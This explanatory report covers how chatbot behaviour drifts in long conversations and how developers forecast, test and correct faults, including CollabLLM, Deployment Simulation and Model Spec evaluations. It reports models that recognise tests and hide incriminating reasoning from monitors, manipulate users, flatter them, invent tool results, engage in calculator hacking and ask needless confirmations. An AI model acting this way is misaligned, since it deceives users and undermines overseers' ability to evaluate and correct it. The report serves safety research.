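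Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described further training to notice warning signs that build up gradually, along with short notes that carry serious safety concerns from one chat to another. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the two announcements must use different tests, and the second doesn't give the underlying scores. Together they suggest that training can reduce this kind of drift, but they don't show how much remains.

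### Rewarding the conversation

The direct remedy is to score a reply by how the conversation turns out. XiaoIce's count of turns per session was an early reward of this kind. CollabLLM uses a more careful one, in which the reward for a reply is

E[ R( conversation so far + reply + what follows ) ]

The average is over possible continuations of the conversation, which the policy and a simulated user generate for a few turns. R is the sum of a score for the success of the final result, a judge's score for how interactive the conversation was, and a penalty for the amount of text the user has to deal with.

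Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on document editing, programming and mathematics. Accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for a model simply told to ask questions. A version of the reward with the same components but no look-ahead did worse, so looking ahead contributed to the gain. In a trial where 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

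CollabLLM also learned to ask too many questions. On a separate test of ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. By these figures, the original model makes fewer mistakes overall if less than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The judge's score for interactivity may have encouraged needless questions, since they also count as interaction.

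The simulated user is the weakest part of such methods. It is usually a chat model told to play a person, and chat models are trained to be helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little frustration and gave more positive feedback, so assistants succeeded with them more often than with people. A policy trained on such users gets unrealistic conversations and an inflated reward.

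Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of user simulator affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same judges and rubric and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a chat model playing a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on messages people had typed in WildChat. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the original assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, even though its reward had risen during training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of the time. Giving role-playing simulators varied personalities helped somewhat on a benchmark. Making them larger did not help, but a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

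CollabLLM's simulator was also a role-player, yet its assistant did better with real people. The reason isn't clear, because the two studies differ in tasks, rewards and base models. CollabLLM's reward compared results with reference solutions, which may have made it depend less on how realistic the simulated user was.

Training on real users' messages avoids the problem of making simulated users realistic. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* found that users retry a request with some correction or added detail in 26.5% of their WildChat messages, and in 83% of those after the fifth turn. The researchers used these follow-ups in a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. For example, when a user complains that an answer lacks statistics, the model rewrites the answer to include them, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite. For requests without a follow-up, a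 reward model uses a summary of the user's past preferences to pick the best and worst of 64 replies. Ten people preferred the two resulting models to the original Llama-3.1-8B in 73% and 74% of comparisons.

The follow-ups were noisy. Without a reward model to filter out poor rewrites, the first method gained only 2.5 points on the researchers' main test, compared with 23.4 with filtering. The users had also been talking to ChatGPT, and the researchers replaced its replies with Llama's before training, so a complaint in the data may not fit the reply it is attached to. Although the method learns from users' follow-ups, it still trains on one reply at a time and never scores the outcome of the whole conversation.

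Scoring a conversation only at its end creates a problem of delayed credit. If a ten-turn conversation goes badly, a single final score doesn't show which reply was at fault, and training discourages all ten. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) improved a model over several rounds of games with real people, using their reactions as the training signal. The model still performed worse than pairs of humans, and the researchers suspect this was because their method couldn't assign credit over many turns. CollabLLM avoids this problem by comparing continuations from the same point, but it looks only one to three turns ahead because each extra turn adds computation and random variation.

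### The risk of steering the user

A reward for the whole conversation also creates an incentive to change the user. Suppose the reward for the dinner plan is the user's satisfaction at the end. The chatbot could remark early on that good vegetarian meals take hours to cook, and the user might then be pleased with a dull plan. Conversation-level scoring would give that remark part of the credit for the user's later satisfaction, while single-reply scoring would give it none. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues more generally that longer horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate, because many small actions can shift a person even when no single one would be enough.

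Short-term rewards can still be gamed because, as Williams and colleagues note, people may approve of a reply whose harm appears only later. A short horizon can also turn into a long one by accident. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses recommender systems that pick each video by how long they predict the whole session will last. The system makes one choice at a time, but the developer repeatedly retrains the predictor on the sessions those choices produce. Each round of retraining slightly improves the policy for the whole session, and under mild assumptions the process ends at the same policy as full long-horizon reinforcement learning. Chai's reward model, which picked replies by whether the user would keep writing, could also come to optimise for the whole conversation if the company kept retraining it on the conversations it had influenced.

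The risk of rewarding a chatbot for the outcome of a whole conversation depends on what the final score measures. CollabLLM compares the result with a goal set before the conversation began, so a chatbot gains nothing on that part of the reward by persuading the user to want less. A score based on satisfaction or continued use can reward such persuasion, and a chatbot that can tell which users are easily led has more turns in which to influence them. But a fixed goal would also penalise a chatbot for giving someone a good reason to drop a bad plan, so for open-ended advice a developer would need a way to distinguish this from manipulation. CollabLLM's trial recorded satisfaction, document quality and time, none of which can show whether the assistant met people's original aims or changed them.

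## Measuring the gap before and after release

Like every test a company runs on a chatbot, CollabLLM's trial could only provide evidence about what it recorded. Developers mainly rely on offline evaluations with prepared prompts, expert testing, A/B tests, and monitoring of live traffic, each of which can miss faults that another would catch.

### What each test can detect

In an offline evaluation, the model answers a fixed set of prompts and a grader, usually another model, scores the replies. Developers can easily repeat the test on every new version without exposing any user to a bad reply. But it covers only faults that someone thought of, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy when the company updated GPT-4o. Scores on chosen prompts also don't show how often a fault occurs in real use. One of OpenAI's standard tests uses "challenging prompts" drawn from real conversations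 that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

Models can often tell a test from real use. In OpenAI's paper on simulating deployment, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 where transcripts of its own work came from. It labelled 98.9–100% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test when asked may still behave normally in it, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Apollo Research found little misbehaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra, but the news site Transformer reports that Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence either way, because the model so often seemed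 aware of the test.

Expert testers can notice problems that nobody has listed and adapt as a conversation develops, but they read few replies. If a fault occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, testers who read 1,000 have only a 30% chance of seeing it even once. Developers can also easily overrule testers' impressions when the metrics are favourable, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

An A/B test uses real requests, and because it assigns users at random, it can show that the new version changed their behaviour, but not whether the change was good for them. Rare faults also barely affect the averages. If a fault rises from 10 to 20 per 100,000 replies and every affected user gives a thumbs-down, the share of replies with a thumbs-down rises by 0.01 percentage points, which a company would probably not notice. A test that lasts a week, as Meta's did, also misses effects that take longer to appear.

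Monitoring measures how often faults occur in actual use, but only after users have encountered them, and only for faults that the graders check for. Grading every conversation with a reasoning model would be expensive, so OpenAI developed a method called LASER, described in its *Research and Releases*, to select the conversations most worth grading. Some graders also depend on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information there.

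Live rates also change for reasons other than a new model. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks of the same GPT-5 release than between one release and the next, although the largest changes came with new releases. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI was also continuously training the router that chooses which model answers each request, using signals such as users switching models. Anyone who simply compares rates before and after a release can therefore attribute changes to the new model that had other causes.

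### Replaying real conversations

Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, estimates live rates before users meet the new model. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keeps each conversation up to that point. It uses only conversations from users who allow their data to improve models, and removes identifying details.
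2. The new model writes the next reply, in place of the one the older model gave.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. GPT-5 Thinking, with written instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour, labels the replies. The share it labels as faulty is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

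OpenAI applied the method to the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 it tracked 20 categories, of which 11 covered disallowed content and most of the others covered deception. The sample excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. The replayed conversations were realistic enough that GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests about as often as it did real ones (5.1% versus 5.4%).

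### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which faults will become more common. Across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the models' failure rate was zero both before and after the change, so the test showed no direction. Without those cases, Deployment Simulation was right nine times out of ten and the challenging prompts seven. Among the 14 smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times. Deployment Simulation's advantage is therefore limited to large changes and is based on few cases.

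Forecasting the exact rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
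| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The threefold rise in false claims about tools would have been a valuable warning. But calculator hacking, in which the model presents a sum as a web search, was forecast to nearly disappear. Its rate instead more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

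OpenAI also compared the forecasts with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The comparison used a score for how improbable each forecast made the observed result. For a rare fault with forecast rate p and observed rate q, the score per reply is approximately

p − q · log p

Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when p equals q. Deployment Simulation scored better than assuming that nothing would change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. Its largest loss came from the forecast for statements that the model's own reasoning treated as untrue, and its second largest from the forecast for calculator hacking. Its accurate forecast for false claims about tools offset more than half of those two losses.

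Deployment Simulation came closer to the new rates than the old rates did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI argues that large changes matter most for a release decision. That is reasonable, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much. OpenAI acknowledges that if a method sometimes makes large errors, its forecast of a large increase might be either a real warning or one of those errors.

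OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. It later corrected two mistakes that had favoured Deployment Simulation. After the corrections, the method beat rate estimates based on the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, down from eight. Williams and colleagues say this comparison should no longer count as confirmatory.

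### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own live conversations. Because the model and the kind of conversation were the same, a difference from the live rate points to the simulated environment. OpenAI then compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers to openings from the GPT-5.2 period to isolate the effect of using older conversations.

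The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect differences, which OpenAI has since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search may return different pages on different days, and a simulation can't safely let an unreleased model edit a user's files.

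OpenAI tests coding agents by having another model imitate their tools. In a test on about 120,000 Codex sessions by its employees, a judge compared real sessions with simulated ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. OpenAI has since used a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra. It received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

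Deployment Simulation also stops after one reply from the new model, so it doesn't include the user's reaction. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the older model. It therefore can't show a new model going wrong because of its own earlier assumptions or becoming more agreeable over many turns. OpenAI's early experiments with several simulated turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the graders judged only the last reply, so neither the forecasts nor the live rates would include harm that builds up through replies that each look acceptable.

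Sample size also limits the method. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that sends a billion replies a day, a fault at that threshold would occur 5,000 times a day. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so developers still need targeted tests for rare and serious failures.

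### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay openings from WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

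*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. When given WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in live use, although the old conversations contained no examples of it. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, so the researchers also tried hiding it from the grader. Hiding it raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

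WildChat was much less useful for faults connected with tools and longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Individual forecasts could also be far off, since the range containing 95% of them extended to roughly elevenfold errors. An outsider could use WildChat to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to check a company's claim that it had halved how often a fault occurs.

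Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of these models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations about serious misconduct, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll leave open whether this is because everyday conversations reveal a general tendency that also matters in serious situations, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as hallucination.

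### Testing models against their developers' documents

A grader can also compare replies with the developer's behaviour document. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested a minimal requirement, that a company's model should follow the company's own document when the same company's model is the judge. They split three documents into 118 statements, had GPT-4.1 write test prompts and kept 20 prompts for each statement. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

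These rates are not a fair ranking of the companies. The researchers tested each company's models against a different document, used a different judge for each, and deliberately mixed easy and difficult prompts. For Google, they used the rules DeepMind wrote for Sparrow in 2022. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan says it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

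OpenAI released a larger test of compliance with its Model Spec in March 2026. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts that test 225 clauses. Each prompt has a short rubric, which people checked. GPT-5 Thinking receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times. The reply counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

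| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Some of the improvement since GPT-4o is an artefact, because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The highest-scoring model also did the grading, and may have scored its own replies too generously. With 596 prompts, its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could be due to chance alone. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, since the prompts are mostly simple and the scores aren't weighted by how important or common each situation is.

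Anthropic appears to choose harder cases. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, an unofficial summary of its method, a model writes scenarios in which Claude's constitution calls for Claude to act differently from a generically well-behaved model.

### When the document is the problem

A low score can also come from a badly worded specification. OpenAI's Model Spec required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit its lack of training. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the judges marked models non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save someone's life. If the same judges had supplied the training reward, the model would have learned to withhold the instructions.

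In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such problems by having models write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. One example was a demand for a one-paragraph promise, without caveats, to a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve costs. Three judges checked replies from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of the requests where their replies differed most. If five very different replies all fail, the spec may allow no acceptable reply, although the models may also share a weakness from their training.

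The judges often disagreed. Each pair agreed on 68–77% of replies, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a user requested a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, one judge passed the course because it contained nothing false, while another failed it because it considered leaving out established science inaccurate. A policy trained on either judge's verdicts would learn that judge's interpretation of the Model Spec.

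In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) avoided the difficulty of interpreting models' behaviour by examining only the text of the specification. They divided the August 2026 Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority. Claude Opus 5 then looked for pairs of rules that no single reply could satisfy. To report a pair, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the document settled the conflict. It reported 13 pairs, and two human reviewers accepted five.

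In one accepted case, a developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to translate without comment when a program will read the output, and another requires it to point out false premises. In a second case, a user wants comments added to code that contains a syntax error. The model should leave everything else unchanged, but it should also return code that runs.

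A third case concerns sycophancy. A parent describes conduct that endangers a child, then asks for reassurance that she is not a bad mother. Under one rule, the model may be polite to avoid worsening concerns about self-image, and under another it should not flatter. This looks more like an ambiguity than a contradiction, because the first rule permits politeness without requiring it, so an honest and kind reply could satisfy both. The two rules could still confuse a grader. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions. Five problems among 405 rules is few, but the search covered only contradictions between rules of equal authority, so it would have missed a single badly worded rule such as the one about CPR.

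### Comparing corrections

The fastest corrections usually don't fix the underlying cause. No published study has tested the main options side by side, but some companies have explained what they did, which allows a rough comparison.

| Correction | How soon it worked | What it can reach | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the system prompt | The same night for GPT-4o | Visible behaviour, whatever the cause | The learned tendency and the reward behind it |
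| Rolling back | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything that arrived with the new version | Faults the older version already had |
| Removing a reward | After further training | A reward that favours the wrong thing | Habits the model has already learned |
| Filtering training data | After further training | Habits that the model copies from examples | Faults that a reward keeps producing |
| Retraining with new data or rewards | Hours to months | Any cause, if the developer has identified it | Causes that the developer has misdiagnosed |

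A prompt change is useful when the developer doesn't yet know the cause or can't wait for a new model. OpenAI used one to curb mentions of goblins in Codex. A prompt change is also the easiest correction to get wrong. Chan cites an unauthorised change in July 2025 to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then made frequent antisemitic comments. A rollback is safer because the company already knows how the older version behaves, but it removes the update's improvements. The fault may also return in the next version if the reward stays the same.

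Removing a reward and filtering the data each reach what the other leaves, and OpenAI did both with the goblins.

Retraining can take only hours when the problem is narrow and feedback is plentiful, as at Cursor. Retraining for sensitive conversations takes more care. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to GPT-5 Instant, and compared the 3 October 2025 version with the 15 August version. It reports that the work led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its intended behaviour.

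How to retrain the model depends on what caused the gap. If the written guidelines omit something, the developer has to revise them and relabel the data. If the reward scores replies incorrectly, the developer needs a better grader or new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues' results favour restarting from an earlier model after over-optimisation, rather than continuing from the damaged one. If good behaviour doesn't carry over to real use, more varied training can help.

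### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can check a published behaviour document for contradictions and test the public version of a model against it. Researchers can also replay conversations from WildChat. They can't check the rates a company measures in live traffic, its A/B results or its reward weights, and they usually can't read the chain of thought. When OpenAI reports that calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 per 100,000 replies, the public has to trust its sample and its grader.

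Chan proposes that companies publish a test result for every behaviour their documents describe, or explain why there is none, and continue reporting after release. They could also list serious violations in one place and say which measurements would lead them to roll a model back. Chan also suggests using a signature from the company's hardware to let outsiders confirm that the system prompt in use matches the published one, though this might slow the service.

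Publishing more numbers has limits. Chan points out that outsiders may not know how to interpret a difference between 95% and 98% adherence, and that a low score may mean only that a behaviour is hard to teach. Pressure to report high adherence could also lead companies to write vaguer documents or leave out the behaviours their models are most likely to get wrong.
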